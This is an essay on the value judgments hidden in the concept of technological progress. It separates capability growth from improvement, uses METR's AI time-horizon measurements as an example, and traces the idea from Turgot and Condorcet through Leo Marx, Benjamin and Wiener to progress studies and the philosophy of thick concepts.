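# Hidden value judgments in the concept of technological progress

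## What does it mean to say that technology has progressed?

Technological progress commonly means growth in what people can do with their knowledge and tools. Historians apply the phrase to the printing press and the steam engine, and engineers apply it to faster chips. Most speakers also mean that things are better than they were. In *Progress by Enlightenment*, the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto (2011) described progress as a value-laden notion, ambiguous in many ways even within one area such as technology. The ambiguity matters in the dispute over how fast companies and governments should develop artificial intelligence, because people on both sides appeal to progress.

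### Change, capability growth and improvement

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi (2025) recalls in *Précis* that a few decades ago, anyone who wanted to make a quick call needed coins and might have to queue at a phone booth. Her son can hardly picture a social life without smartphones. Most of the booths have gone, and people now carry phones in their pockets. This is a change, and reporting it requires no opinion about phones. A person can also now call almost anyone from almost anywhere. This is capability growth, an increase in what people can do with available knowledge and tools. The term implies no judgment about whether the increase is good. An observer could confirm the increase by counting the places from which a call is possible.

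Someone who says that life is better with smartphones than with phone booths is claiming an improvement. An improvement is a change that makes things better overall by a stated standard of value, which is whatever someone uses to judge one state better than another, such as welfare or freedom. Two people can agree on every fact about what phones do and still disagree about whether they have made life better, because one is thinking of the driver who can call an ambulance from the roadside and the other is thinking of the manager who can now reach an employee at dinner.

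The same separation applies to AI. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, publishes a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. The testers estimate how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, run a model on the tasks several times, and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compared two models that Anthropic released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about twelve. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities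 are improving rapidly* that, in November 2026, the capabilities of public models that matter for AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The release of Opus 4.6 after Opus 4.5 is a change, while its ability to complete longer software tasks is capability growth, within limits that METR acknowledges. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results that a program can check. In a January note on the measure's weaknesses, METR (2026) added that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also warned that a horizon of a given number of hours does not mean every shorter task should be handed over, since some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

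Even a perfect measure of how much capability has grown would not establish whether that growth is an improvement. A model that can handle longer cybersecurity tasks is more useful both to engineers who repair flaws and to intruders who exploit them, so judging whether it is an improvement overall requires weighing the benefit against the harm.

Ordinary English uses the same words for better performance and for a change that is good. The title of the paper by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as "improving", which is true in the sense that a model that solves more tasks is better at solving tasks. But that is a standard of performance, and a burglar who practices improves in the same sense.

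In *Understanding scientific progress*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén (2021) distinguishes changes that constitute scientific progress from changes that promote it. A change constitutes progress if it is an improvement whatever else follows from it, and promotes progress if it is an improvement only because of what it brings about or makes more likely. This distinction helps clarify how growth in capability bears on improvement. If we apply it to medicine and judge improvement by welfare, the discovery of penicillin promoted improvement, while the recovery of a patient who would otherwise have died of an infected cut constituted it. That recovery also depended on factories, prices and hospitals. As Jaeggi points out, the discovery alone did not guarantee anyone access to the drug.

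A person who values freedom, and understands it as the range of things people are able to do, will count some growth in capability as an improvement in itself. That view is respectable, but it is a value judgment that its holder has to defend, because it does not follow from the meaning of "capability".

### A direction and a standard

In The Roots of Progress' *What is progress?* (2024), Jason Crawford, who founded an organisation to study and promote progress, starts by defining progress in its most basic sense as advance along a path, or from one state to another that counts as more advanced by some standard. Progress in this sense can be bad, as in Crawford's example of the progress of a disease. When a doctor reports that a cancer has progressed from an early stage to a late one, the stages are the path and further spread is the direction, but each step is worse for the patient's health.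 The example shows that ordering states from less to more advanced is different from ranking them from worse to better, though the word "progress" usually implies both.

Philosophers often use "progress" more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) treats "change" and "development" as neutral terms and reserves "progress" for a step to a state that is better than the last by some criterion. In that usage, the cancer develops but does not progress. Whether the everyday word always carries praise, as thick concepts such as "cruel" carry blame, is a separate question. In either usage, the statement that something has progressed is incomplete without answers to Crawford's questions: "advancement along what path, in what direction, by what standard?"

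Crawford himself sorts progress into types. Scientific progress consists of more knowledge and better explanations, technological progress of more inventions that work better and let people do more, and economic progress of more production, infrastructure and wealth. He groups these three as material progress. Together with advances in social organisation, such as corporations and bureaucracies, they make up progress in capabilities, "our ability to do whatever it is we decide on". Because this definition leaves open what people decide on, Crawford distinguishes progress in capabilities from progress in outcomes, or ultimate progress, which is advance toward the good. In this report's terms, progress in capabilities is close to capability growth, and progress in outcomes is improvement.

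What counts as ultimate progress depends on a theory of value, and Crawford shows how widely such theories can differ. His own standard is human well-being, which includes health, happiness, knowledge, beauty and adventure. The biologist David Graber valued wild nature for its own sake and ranked it above human happiness. One Lutheran judged a society chiefly by the share of its people who are baptised and regularly attend church. Suppose engineers dam a free-flowing river to light a city. All three can agree that capability has grown. The dam is probably an improvement by Crawford's standard, a loss by Graber's, and neither by the Lutheran's unless it affects baptism or church attendance.

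The last use of "progress" is the unqualified one, as in "the progress of mankind". Crawford takes this to mean material, social and human progress together, and says openly that the idea rests on the premise that progress in capabilities does, on the whole, lead to progress in outcomes. This premise is a claim about the world, which may well be true but can't be made true by definition. Jaeggi thinks that few people still believe in an automatic connection, and finds the opposite view, that technical and social change are independent, just as unconvincing. Falling child mortality, which owed much to science and technology, made family life more intimate, and the printing press made possible the public debate on which modern democracies depend. If she is right, we have to establish case by case how large the effect is, and even whether it is good or bad.

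### In one respect and overall

A technology can advance in one respect and decline in another. Dellsén makes a similar point about science, where a single episode may bring progress on one topic and regress (a change for the worse by the standard in use) on another. He suggests that overall progress is the sum of the gains and losses across topics. Even overall progress in science, he notes, would not necessarily make the world better, since other things may have deteriorated meanwhile.

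The same arithmetic works for the telephone. Suppose the smartphone brings a gain of 3 in ease of contact and a loss of 2 in undisturbed time. With equal weights the total is 3 − 2 = 1, which is progress overall. Someone who gives undisturbed time double weight gets 3 − 4 = −1, which is regress. The facts are the same in both sums. The value judgment lies in the weights, which come from the standard of value and can't be supplied by further research on phones. Adding up also assumes that the two goods share a common scale, which a critic may reject. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Once phone booths are gone, a person without a mobile phone can do less than before.

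In conversation the respect tends to drop out. Two lines are enough to show it:

> The new model is better than the old one at long software tasks.
>
> So AI has got better.

The first line specifies what AI has got better at and the second does not, so the listener has to fill that in. If the second line means only that AI has got better at long software tasks, it follows from the first but adds nothing. If it means that AI has got better at tasks in general, it does not follow, because performance on software tasks can improve with little or no improvement in visual work. Nor does it follow if the listener takes it to mean that AI now does more good than it did, because that conclusion is about value and the premise is only about performance. Likewise, if a new model is worse than its predecessor at admitting ignorance, it does not follow that AI has got worse.

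Careful writers say in what respect a technology has progressed. METR (2026), for example, judged Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results someone can check. A headline would probably leave out "on verifiable tasks". Jaeggi regards it as trivial that there is progress in some areas or respects, but thinks it is debatable whether the many local advances add up to progress in a comprehensive sense.

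### Towards a goal or away from a problem

Even progress in a single respect can be measured either by the distance left to a goal or by the distance covered from a starting point. Jaeggi illustrates the first measure with a hiker who has set out for a summit. The hiker makes progress by getting closer to the summit, and cannot tell whether the path is the right one without knowing the destination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second with a traveller who only wants to get as far as possible from home in Helsinki. A traveller going to San Francisco would instead have to measure the distance left. The two measures determine each other only if there is a single road, because otherwise someone can travel a long way from Helsinki without getting any closer to San Francisco.

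The picture of progress as a climb towards a summit fits most technology badly. Jaeggi observes that the people who developed the first punch-card systems did not have the laptop in mind, and that whoever invented the wheel was not working towards the racing car. Like the philosopher Philip Kitcher, she prefers to see progress as movement away from a problem. In the summary of a lecture on the sciences and the arts, Kitcher calls this pragmatic progress, which people make by solving some of the problems of their present state, without needing to come closer to a goal.

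This is useful for judging technology, since people can agree that an infection is a problem without agreeing on what an ideal society would look like. But someone still needs a standard for deciding what counts as a problem. A companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, reports that philosophers have used different standards. In Kitcher's account of the origins of ethics, the problems are failures of altruism, when members of a group disregard one another's interests. For the economist Friedrich Hayek, progress is whatever better satisfies human desires or achieves goals more effectively. An invention that satisfies many desires but sets people against each other would solve a problem on Hayek's account and create one on Kitcher's.

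Jaeggi resists the demand to define the good before judging progress. She judges the way a society changes by whether it learns from its crises or blocks that learning. This is also a demanding standard, and it matters most when we ask how a new capability could be a step backwards.

In AI, it matters in practice whether progress is measured by movement towards a goal or by problems solved. A company that aims to build a machine able to do any human job can count each longer task its systems complete as a step towards that goal. People who do not share the goal have no reason to call the step progress just because it brings the goal closer. They may still welcome it if it helps with a problem they recognise, such as a disease without a treatment, and they can ask whether it has created a new problem.

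### What depends on the definition

One simple argument for faster work on AI is that progress is good and faster work on AI brings more progress, so faster work on AI is good. If "progress" means improvement, the first premise is true by definition, but the second needs evidence that faster work on AI makes things better. If "progress" means capability growth, the second premise is easy to accept, but the first needs evidence that such growth is good. An argument that uses "progress" to mean improvement in the first premise and capability growth in the second makes both easy to accept, but it equivocates, so its conclusion does not follow.

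A simple argument for slowing down AI development is that a technology that endangers people is not real progress, so a slowdown sacrifices no progress. Here "real progress" means improvement, so the conclusion holds only if AI's dangers outweigh its benefits, which the definition does not show. A slowdown might still sacrifice a good deal of capability growth, some of which might have helped cure people.

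Even a careful writer can easily use both senses in one piece, as Crawford does. He says that the idea of progress is inherently the idea that progress is good overall, and a little later that progress is "not automatically good" and needs steering. The statements are compatible if the first is about the whole, including outcomes, and the second is about growing capabilities, but readers have to work out that distinction themselves. His outline of the field, The Roots of Progress' *What is a “philosophy of progress?”*, lists definition and evaluation as separate topics and puts "is progress good?" under evaluation, a question worth asking only if the definition hasn't already answered it.

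The choice of definition also changes what each side can argue. If progress is good by definition, nobody can coherently oppose it, so a critic of fast AI development has to deny that the new models are progress, however capable they are. If progress means growth in capability, the critic can accept that AI is progressing very fast and still object to the speed, and the advocate has to explain what good the speed does. Readers can therefore test any argument about the speed of AI by applying each definition in turn, then checking which premises need evidence and whether that evidence exists.

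## How did better technology come to count as progress in itself?

The eighteenth-century writers who made progress a theory of all history valued new knowledge and tools because they expected these to lead to freer people and better lives. That was a prediction that could turn out false. Over the next century and a half, it became common, at least in the United States, to treat the machinery itself as progress.

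### Knowledge, freedom and well-being

On 11 December 1750 Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, who was 23 and would later run France's finances, gave a lecture at the Sorbonne on the whole course of human history, *On the Successive Advances of the Human Mind*. He argued that plants and animals repeat the same cycle in every generation, whereas people can speak and write, and so pass on a common stock of knowledge that each age enlarges. In his account, knowledge and society help each other. Farming feeds more people than it employs, so the others move into towns and live by trade and crafts. Some of them gain leisure, and the talented use it to pursue the sciences, whose progress helps the rest of society advance. Turgot thought even conquest helps in the end, because it merges small states into large ones and pushes war out to the frontiers. Humanity as a whole, he said, "marches always, although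 slowly, towards still higher perfection".

Turgot thought progress was uneven. He saw general decline from the reign of Augustus to the fall of Rome, which he blamed on tyranny and luxury, among other causes.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician who took up many of Turgot's ideas, wrote his own history, *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind*, during the Terror, the most violent phase of the French Revolution. He divided the past into nine eras and made the future the tenth. His themes for the tenth are inequality among nations, inequality within them and the perfecting of the human species, so better machines were only part of what he had in mind.

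According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both men believed that scientific discovery and political freedom strengthen each other over the long term and together make people better off, though neither defined well-being rigorously. The lack of a rigorous definition does little harm as long as knowledge, freedom and well-being rise together, but it matters when they don't, because someone then has to say which of them progress consists in.

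Condorcet's own history contains such cases. Medieval knights had armour, trained warhorses and weapons that no ordinary worker could afford or find time to master, so they could kill with little risk to themselves. As this military technique advanced, freedom shrank, and natural equality gave way to what Condorcet called "a manufactured inequality of strength". Learning collapsed in western Europe in the same era, yet domestic slavery, which had disgraced learned Greece, disappeared from the region. He thought the end of slavery later enabled people to know true liberty, though the serfs of the time gained little. Condorcet saw these as episodes in a longer rise, but even a reader who accepts that learns little from it about whether the next invention will do good.

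In 1750, the year of Turgot's lecture, Jean-Jacques Rousseau denied that advances in knowledge make people better off. His *Discourse on the Sciences and Arts* answered a prize question from the Academy of Dijon, which asked whether the revival of the sciences and arts had purified morals. Rousseau argued that people had become more corrupt as their sciences and arts advanced, and that these had added nothing to their true happiness. He accepted that people knew more and could do more, which this report calls capability growth, but denied that this was an improvement. The fact that corruption grew alongside learning does not prove that learning caused it, and Turgot could answer that Rome's luxury had passed while its learning survived. But Turgot also needed more than a parallel rise to show that knowledge makes people better off.

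### From expectation to law

Turgot and Condorcet based their case for progress on causes that could fail. According to the Encyclopedia, G. W. F. Hegel held that history has a goal of its own and is the process in which Spirit, whose essence is freedom, gradually takes shape in political institutions. He traced this process from the despotisms of Asia through Greece and Rome to the constitutional monarchy of his own Prussia, a sequence that many later philosophers have criticised as Eurocentric. On this view, wars and other disasters are necessary steps towards freedom, and nobody's choices can change history's direction.

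Karl Marx also thought history moves toward a goal, but he gave a different account of what drives it. He held that a society's productive forces, meaning its material and technological resources, determine its property relations in the long run and, through them, much else about the society. Technology therefore plays a larger part in his account than in that of Turgot, who thought that talent and science depend on good political institutions. But Marx still saw the goal of history as the liberation of human capacities, not better machines, and he predicted that capitalism would turn into communism on the way.

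Anyone who believes in a law of history can assume what Turgot had to argue for. Suppose a new loom impoverishes the weavers who work it. If every stage of history must lead to freedom, the loom still counts as an advance because of what will come later, and no evidence about the weavers can show that it was a step back.

Immanuel Kant also wrote of a hidden plan of nature, which sounds like the same idea. The Encyclopedia prefers to read him as asking people only to act as if nature had such a plan, because they need hope in order to act responsibly. Other scholars dispute this. Either way, Kant's explanation of how progress could come about concerns people and institutions. People want both to dominate one another and to have company, a mixture he called "unsocial sociability", and the conflict pushes them to develop reason and live under law. Citizens of a republic are reluctant to consent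 to a war because they would bear its burdens, and peace then improves conditions at home. People may fail to build such republics, so progress is possible but not certain. On this account, more powerful technology does not guarantee improvement when institutions are bad.

### Leo Marx on means and ends

None of these philosophers equated technical advance with progress. The American historian Leo Marx (2010) tried to explain in *Technology* how people came to do so. In the seventeenth century, he wrote, "progress" commonly described step-by-step advances in some limited enterprise, such as making telescopes. As examples accumulated, writers extended the word until it covered all of history. The radicals who did this, among them Turgot, Condorcet, Thomas Paine, Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson, celebrated inventions as a means to progress, which they measured by people's liberation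 from kings, nobles and churches and by the founding of just, peaceful societies based on the consent of the governed. Franklin turned down the chance of a lucrative patent on his new stove, saying that people who benefit from others' inventions should be glad to serve others with their own.

Leo Marx contrasted this with a speech that Senator Daniel Webster gave in November 1847 at the opening of a stretch of railway in New Hampshire. Webster called the era almost miraculous and cited steam power and the telegraph as proof. Leo Marx argued that Webster's speech treated the railway as a perfect icon of progress, and no longer as a means of progress towards something else.

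He gave several reasons for the shift. The republican revolutions seemed to have succeeded, so their political aims felt less urgent. Manufacturing was making fortunes, and Webster's most influential constituents were factory owners, merchants and financiers. The Boston merchants who founded the textile mills at Lowell worried about conditions in the factories, but thought that private philanthropy fulfilled their duty and that the machines would bring prosperity to all in the long run. Machines were also easier to see than political achievements such as a just constitution. John Stuart Mill observed in 1840 that people needed only to see a locomotive to learn that the present was better than the past.

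Some contemporaries objected. Henry David Thoreau, who was living at Walden Pond in the year of Webster's speech, called modern inventions "improved means to an unimproved end". But by the late nineteenth century, the technocratic view had largely prevailed. In an earlier essay, summarised in The Frailest Thing's *Leo Marx on the Sources of our Technological Pessimism*, Leo Marx wrote that Americans had come to treat the improvement of technology as "the basis and the measure" of society's progress. On that view, a faster train counts as progress without further question, whereas Franklin or Jefferson would have asked what kind of society it was helping to build.

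### The word "technology"

Leo Marx's evidence includes the recent origin of the word "technology" in its present sense. From the seventeenth century it meant a branch of learning, or a treatise, about the mechanic arts. The founders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still had technical education in mind when they chose the name in 1861. Arnold Toynbee spoke of "inventions" and "improvements" in his 1880–81 lectures on the Industrial Revolution, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1911 had no entry for technology. Around 1900 Thorstein Veblen and a few other American writers, who knew the German debate about *Technik*, began to use the word for the mechanic arts themselves. It became popular only in the 1930s.

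Leo Marx argued that the word "technology" caught on because the older words no longer fitted. A loom is a machine, but a railway also needs track, stations, a corporation with a great deal of capital, trained crews and standard time zones. "Mechanic arts" suggested men with dirty hands at workbenches, while "technology" suggested science and the university. The new word was so general that speakers could use it without mentioning the owners and officials who decide what a system is for. His example was the stock sentence that the cotton-picking machine transformed the agriculture of the American South and sent Black farm workers to northern cities, which leaves out the people who bought the machines and dismissed the workers. People who believe that technology changes society by itself can easily come to treat advances in technology as a measure of social progress.

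Historians have confirmed much of the story about the word but corrected one part. For over a century, scholars including Leo Marx credited the Harvard lecturer Jacob Bigelow with the modern sense of "technology" because he published *Elements of Technology* in 1829. Eric Schatzberg and Ruth Oldenziel showed that Bigelow meant the study of the arts, hardly used the word after the title page, and dropped it from the title in 1840. Leo Marx accepted the correction, which helps his case because it dates the modern sense even later. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom *Against the Megamachine* quotes, also found that in the twentieth century the word spread from the practical arts to machines, organisations and methods of every kind.

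The claim about values is less secure than the claim about vocabulary, because it rests heavily on a few prominent figures, some of whom fit the pattern imperfectly. Webster still thought about ends. *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that he also praised the railway as a social equaliser, because rich and poor could both ride on it, and acknowledged that its builders would deface fields and fill up valleys. The sociologist Robert Nisbet (1975), in *Turgot and the Contexts of Progress*, found that Turgot judged political structures by whether they promoted the kind of liberty that alone could result in progress. That makes liberty at least partly a means to progress, whereas Leo Marx treats it as the measure of progress. Also, if Webster's generation had already changed its idea of progress in the 1840s, a word that caught on after 1900 can't have caused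 the change, though it may have made the new idea harder to notice and question.

A cautious version of the thesis is still defensible despite these objections. Both ways of judging machinery existed throughout, but counting better machinery as progress in itself became more common as industry grew.

### What the twentieth century did to the belief

War, colonial rule and environmental damage each undermined the confidence of Webster's age in a different way. Many people in the late nineteenth century had expected trade and the telegraph to draw nations together and make war obsolete. The First World War proved them wrong, and industry made the fighting far more destructive. After 1945, nuclear weapons made it possible for a single decision to undo the gains of centuries. Colonial rule raised the question of whose progress it was. Historians and philosophers of science writing in The Conversation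 point out that talk of progress has often served as an excuse for colonial expropriation. Environmental damage occurred even when people meant well, because the same furnaces and pesticides that produced the benefits also produced the smoke and poisoned the soil.

These events showed that greater technological capability can bring disaster as well as improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a law of steady advance. They did not prove that technology had made life worse on balance.

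Leo Marx thought that equating technology with progress also shaped people's later disappointment with it. The Frailest Thing reports that people who had credited "technology" with progress now blamed it for the damage, and both times overlooked the people who had decided how to use it.

Walter Benjamin, a German Jewish critic in exile from the Nazis, aimed much of his attack in the 1940 "Theses on the Philosophy of History", published in English in *Illuminations* (Benjamin, 1968), at his own side. He argued that Germany's Social Democrats saw technical development as a current carrying the workers forward. They came to regard factory work as a political achievement in itself, and did not ask how its products could benefit workers who had no control over them. Their idea of labour, he wrote, recognised "the progress in the mastery of nature, not the retrogression of society".

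Benjamin accepted that mastery of nature had grown, but he objected that socialists took this as evidence that society was improving, when it was getting worse as fascism rose. He said they believed that humanity itself was progressing and not only its abilities and knowledge, that this progress had no limit, and that nothing could stop it. He thought this belief had badly weakened the German workers' movement, since people who think progress is inevitable have less reason to work for it. He gives little evidence for this historical claim in the theses, which are a few pages of aphorism and image. But even if he overstated the effect, growing mastery of nature doesn't show that society is improving, because a society can become more productive and less free in the same decade.

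Benjamin also had a more radical objection, that every version of the belief in progress pictures history as moving through "homogeneous, empty time", in which each year is one more step along the same road. He instead imagined an angel who faces the past and sees a single catastrophe piling up wreckage, while a storm that people call progress drives him backwards into the future. The image brings the victims back into view, but it offers no way to weigh them against the children whom medicine saved, which anyone judging a particular technology needs to do.

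Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had similar doubts. In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he separated two beliefs that he thought many Americans treated as one. The first is the factual belief that people will keep inventing new ways to control their surroundings, with no end in sight. The second is the ethical belief that this unlimited change is good, which a person can reject while accepting the first.

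Wiener also doubted the factual belief. He argued that rapid invention was a recent exception. One of Columbus's sailors would have been useful on a warship of the American Civil War, and smoothbore muskets never matched the best longbows in accuracy or speed of fire. The pace people now take for granted began well into the nineteenth century, while Europeans were drawing on the resources of newly settled continents. Wiener compared them to the guests at the Mad Hatter's tea party, who move to the next seat whenever they finish the cakes at the last. On a limited planet, greater mastery over nature may leave people more enslaved to it, because once they have remade their surroundings, they must adapt to them and cannot go back. For example, a New Hampshire farm could no longer support itself as it had in 1800.

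The chapter's argument from physics is weaker than its argument from history. Disorder increases in any closed system, and Wiener expected the universe to run down eventually, but he said this remote prospect need not depress anyone. His warning about resources is stronger, though it depends on how fast people find substitutes, which is an empirical question. Wiener also thought that if people became aware of the new needs they had created, they could still meet them for a long time. He objected to the "simple faith in progress", which he called a form of acquiescence and therefore of weakness.

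### Progress studies

In July 2019, Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen tried to restore confidence in progress by calling for a new discipline, "Progress Studies", in *We Need a New Science of Progress*. Collison runs the payments company Stripe, and Cowen is an economist who had argued in 2011 that the United States was stuck on a technological plateau. Jon Baskin, in *Progress Studies*, an interview with Cowen, presents the new field as a response to that stagnation. Collison and Cowen were therefore worried that progress had become too slow, whereas Benjamin and Wiener had worried about people's faith in it.

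Collison and Cowen define progress as the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advancement that has transformed people's lives and raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They want to learn what produces it and to produce more. For example, they cite a finding that long-term grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute made promising scientists 96% more likely to do breakthrough work, and suggest that the usual ways of funding science may be far from the best. They compare the study of progress to medicine, which aims to treat patients as well as to understand them. They answer readers who find the word "progress" too normative by noting that Vannevar Bush based his case for public funding of American science after the Second World War on progress, and that someone has to argue for studying how to improve human well-being.

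The reply is partly fair, since medicine is normative too. But doctors can usually tell whether a patient has recovered, and the definition doesn't make clear how to tell whether a society is better off. It describes progress as advances that raised living standards, which makes progress good by definition, while most of the proposals are about how to get more discovery and innovation. They rest on the premise that more of both will again raise living standards, which Turgot argued for and Webster took for granted.

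The article drew what the economist Diane Coyle (2019) called a flurry of righteous indignation from academics, many of whom pointed to existing work. The scholars in The Conversation traced the study of progress back to the seventeenth century and complained that the new field defined away the hard questions, such as what progress is towards and who pays for it. Coyle acknowledged that many crucial questions about economic progress remain unanswered. The long history of studying progress is a weak objection to a field that promises practical results, but the complaint about the definition is harder to answer. The idea still found followers, and Collison's list of responses includes a new magazine, *Works in Progress*, and a newsletter on innovation.

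Crawford, of The Roots of Progress, has examined why the older confidence collapsed more closely than most of the movement, and he offers his answer as a working hypothesis. He thinks people in the nineteenth century were right to admire growth and trust in reason, but made mistakes that events exposed. They believed that technology would bring peace and that progress was inevitable. They also assumed that they could improve on nature without unintended consequences, and formed societies to introduce European birds and plants to other continents, where some became pests. The world wars damaged their outlook most, but poverty beside new fortunes, contaminated food, lost trades and polluted cities had been weakening it for decades. By the 1960s, critics who preferred sustainability to growth had an explanation for these failures.

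Crawford blames the failure mainly on false beliefs about what technology would do, while Leo Marx blames it mainly on people no longer asking what technology was for. Their remedies overlap more than their diagnoses. Crawford wants a philosophy that takes human well-being as its standard, trusts people to direct their future, and holds that progress is both real and desirable. He does not want to revive the nineteenth-century view, because it would meet the same objections and fail again. A new philosophy would have to explain how progress can be safe and fairly shared, what to do about more destructive weapons, and how moral and social progress can keep up with technical capability. Crawford says he does not have all the answers, and that a philosophy of progress without them would probably deserve to fail.

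## Does the word "progress" describe, praise or do both?

Philosophers disagree about whether approval is part of the meaning of "progress" or something speakers usually convey by using the word. Nerve gas illustrates the difference. The German chemist Gerhard Schrader made the first nerve gas, tabun, in 1936 while looking for new insecticides. It could kill in much smaller doses than the gases used in the First World War. Two people can agree on all this, and that the world would be better off without nerve gas, and still disagree about the sentence "nerve gas was technological progress".

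### Is the praise only suggested?

If "technological progress" means only capability growth, the sentence is true, because armies gained a new ability. A listener may assume the speaker approves, but on this analysis the speaker has only suggested approval and can withdraw it. Philosophers call such suggestions conversational implicatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work". The host infers that the guest isn't coming, but the guest can add "I don't mean that I won't be there" without self-contradiction.

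The same test works on nerve gas, up to a point. Most English speakers would probably accept "Nerve gas was technological progress, but I don't mean that it was good in any way." "Nerve gas was progress, but I don't mean that it was good in any way" sounds more like a mistake. Listeners seem to take "technological progress" as a claim about what the technology can do, and "progress" alone as a claim about whether the world is getting better.

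Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016), in *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, describes a case in which the word "progress" seems neutral even on its own. He sees that builders have finished the first floor of a building. He can naturally say that they have made progress even if he sees nothing valuable in the building. He may mean that the building is closer to a goal that someone else values, or he may believe that the change is valuable if the goal is. Similarly, a historian could say that weapons chemistry progressed towards what generals wanted without sharing their goal.

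Since both explanations mention value, Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks that even this neutral use depends on an evaluative one. This is convincing for a building, which has a plan to complete, but less so for capability growth, because a chemist can establish that a smaller dose kills without knowing what anybody wants. In *On Progress*, a thesis about moral and political progress, Wilkinson (2025) classes technological progress as "non-normative progress", a label that would contradict itself if approval were always part of the meaning of "progress".

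### Is it an evaluation?

Ilkka Niiniluoto takes the opposite view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on scientific progress, he contrasts neutral words such as "change" with the normative word "progress". So someone who says that chemical weapons "changed" between the wars makes no value judgment, while someone who says they "progressed" does. If the standard is human welfare and nerve gas made people worse off, it is false to say that chemical weapons progressed, just as it is false to call a medicine an improvement if it harms patients.

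A general who judges weapons by killing power can call nerve gas progress and be right by that standard. So if "progress" is an evaluative word, we can't tell whether something counts as progress until the speaker names a standard. The adjective "technological" doesn't make clear whether that standard is how well a device works or how well people live.

Niiniluoto has a good reason for distinguishing "progress" from "change". Some scholars hoped to replace questions about what makes science good with historical research on how scientists work. He objects that scientists disagree about what good science is, and that a definition of progress should let people judge both the choices scientists made and those they could have made. Likewise, if technological progress were whatever engineers went on to build, the word would be useless for judging whether they should have built something else.

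Caruana (2002), in *Science and Progress*, also argues that calling something progress requires a value judgment. He rejects a proposal to define biological progress as growth in the variety and total mass of living things, because overpopulation adds to that mass and "cannot be called progress". He then generalises with an argument that the philosopher G. E. Moore used about "good". A person can grant that a change has every feature on a list that is supposed to define progress and still sensibly ask whether it was progress, so no such list gives the whole meaning. For example, it is sensible to ask whether nerve gas was progress, even though it let armies do more.

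The argument proves less than it seems to. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. An engineer who uses "technological progress" to mean growth in capability would also assume the question was about some other kind of progress. Caruana himself writes that people sometimes became worse off than their predecessors despite "all the progress as regards transportation, communication and medical practice".

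Praise cannot be the whole meaning of the word either. When Rønnow-Rasmussen's favourite football team scores, he counts it as a change for the better but not necessarily as progress. Jaeggi imagines waking up one morning able to fly. Even if she had always wanted to, it would be odd to say she had made progress in flying overnight, because she would hardly have learned anything. Calling a change progress seems to convey that it is welcome, and also something about how it came about or where it leads.

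### Can description and praise come apart?

Many ethical words describe and evaluate at once. Bernard Williams called the concepts behind them "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Calling an act bad tells us little about what happened, but calling it selfish also implies that someone put their own interests ahead of other people's. Williams described thick concepts as "guided by the world", because whether they apply depends on the facts, and as "action-guiding", because when they apply they often give someone a reason to act. Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to attack the sharp division between facts and values. A historian who calls a king cruel both describes and condemns him, and Putnam thought that nobody could separate the description from the condemnation.

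Jaeggi counts progress among ethically thick concepts, along with cruelty, exploitation, alienation and kitsch. She calls it an "ethically thick processual concept", in which description and evaluation are "indissolubly connected". It is "processual" because calling a change progress evaluates how the change happens and not only the result. This is why she thinks people can judge progress without first defining the good. In her view, they find out what is good partly by understanding progress.

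John McDowell made the best-known argument that description and evaluation can't be separated. Suppose an outsider cannot adopt, even in imagination, the sexual morality behind the word "lewd". If the word were a neutral description plus disapproval, the outsider could learn the description and then apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought an outsider couldn't do this with evaluative words, and concluded that no neutral description applies to the same things as such a word.

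"Technological progress" does not pass this test for a thick concept very well. An outsider with no interest in human welfare could learn to use the phrase much as engineers do, by checking whether each new device does more than earlier ones, works faster or uses fewer resources. The outsider would apply it to nerve gas, and many engineers would agree. But the outsider could not tell when to apply "progress" alone, in remarks about the end of slavery or the decline of churchgoing, without knowing what the speakers valued. Jaeggi's claim is therefore more plausible for social progress, her main subject, than for technological progress.

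One of her own sentences also suggests this. She writes that "progress in the development of productive forces" that goes badly for individuals and for the world "is simply not progress". This makes sense if "progress" means growth in capability the first time and improvement the second. If description and praise were inseparable in every use, she would be contradicting herself. A defender could reply that the first use has implied quotation marks, as when someone says that a friend's kindness was no kindness at all.

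Other philosophers, including R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, hold that thick concepts split into a description and an attitude. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka have shown how to split them without assuming that McDowell's outsider could succeed. On their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means that it is good and that it has certain features, not listed in the definition, that make any distribution with them good. The outsider fails because he doesn't know which features those are, even though the definition contains only the general word "good" and neutral description. "Progress" could similarly mean a change that is good because the direction in which it moves things has certain unlisted features. On that definition, anyone who thinks nerve gas moved things in a bad direction should say it is false that nerve gas was progress.

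Blackburn adds that critics need to be able to separate description from evaluation. He gives the example of calling adult women "cute", which combines a description of a childlike, unthreatening appearance with admiration for it. A critic who thinks the appearance does not deserve admiration must be able to describe it without admiring it. Likewise, someone who objects to celebrating every gain in power must be able to report a gain without celebrating it. Philosophers who think thick concepts can't be split in this way may reply that the concept still implies a rough description, and that this is enough for the critic.

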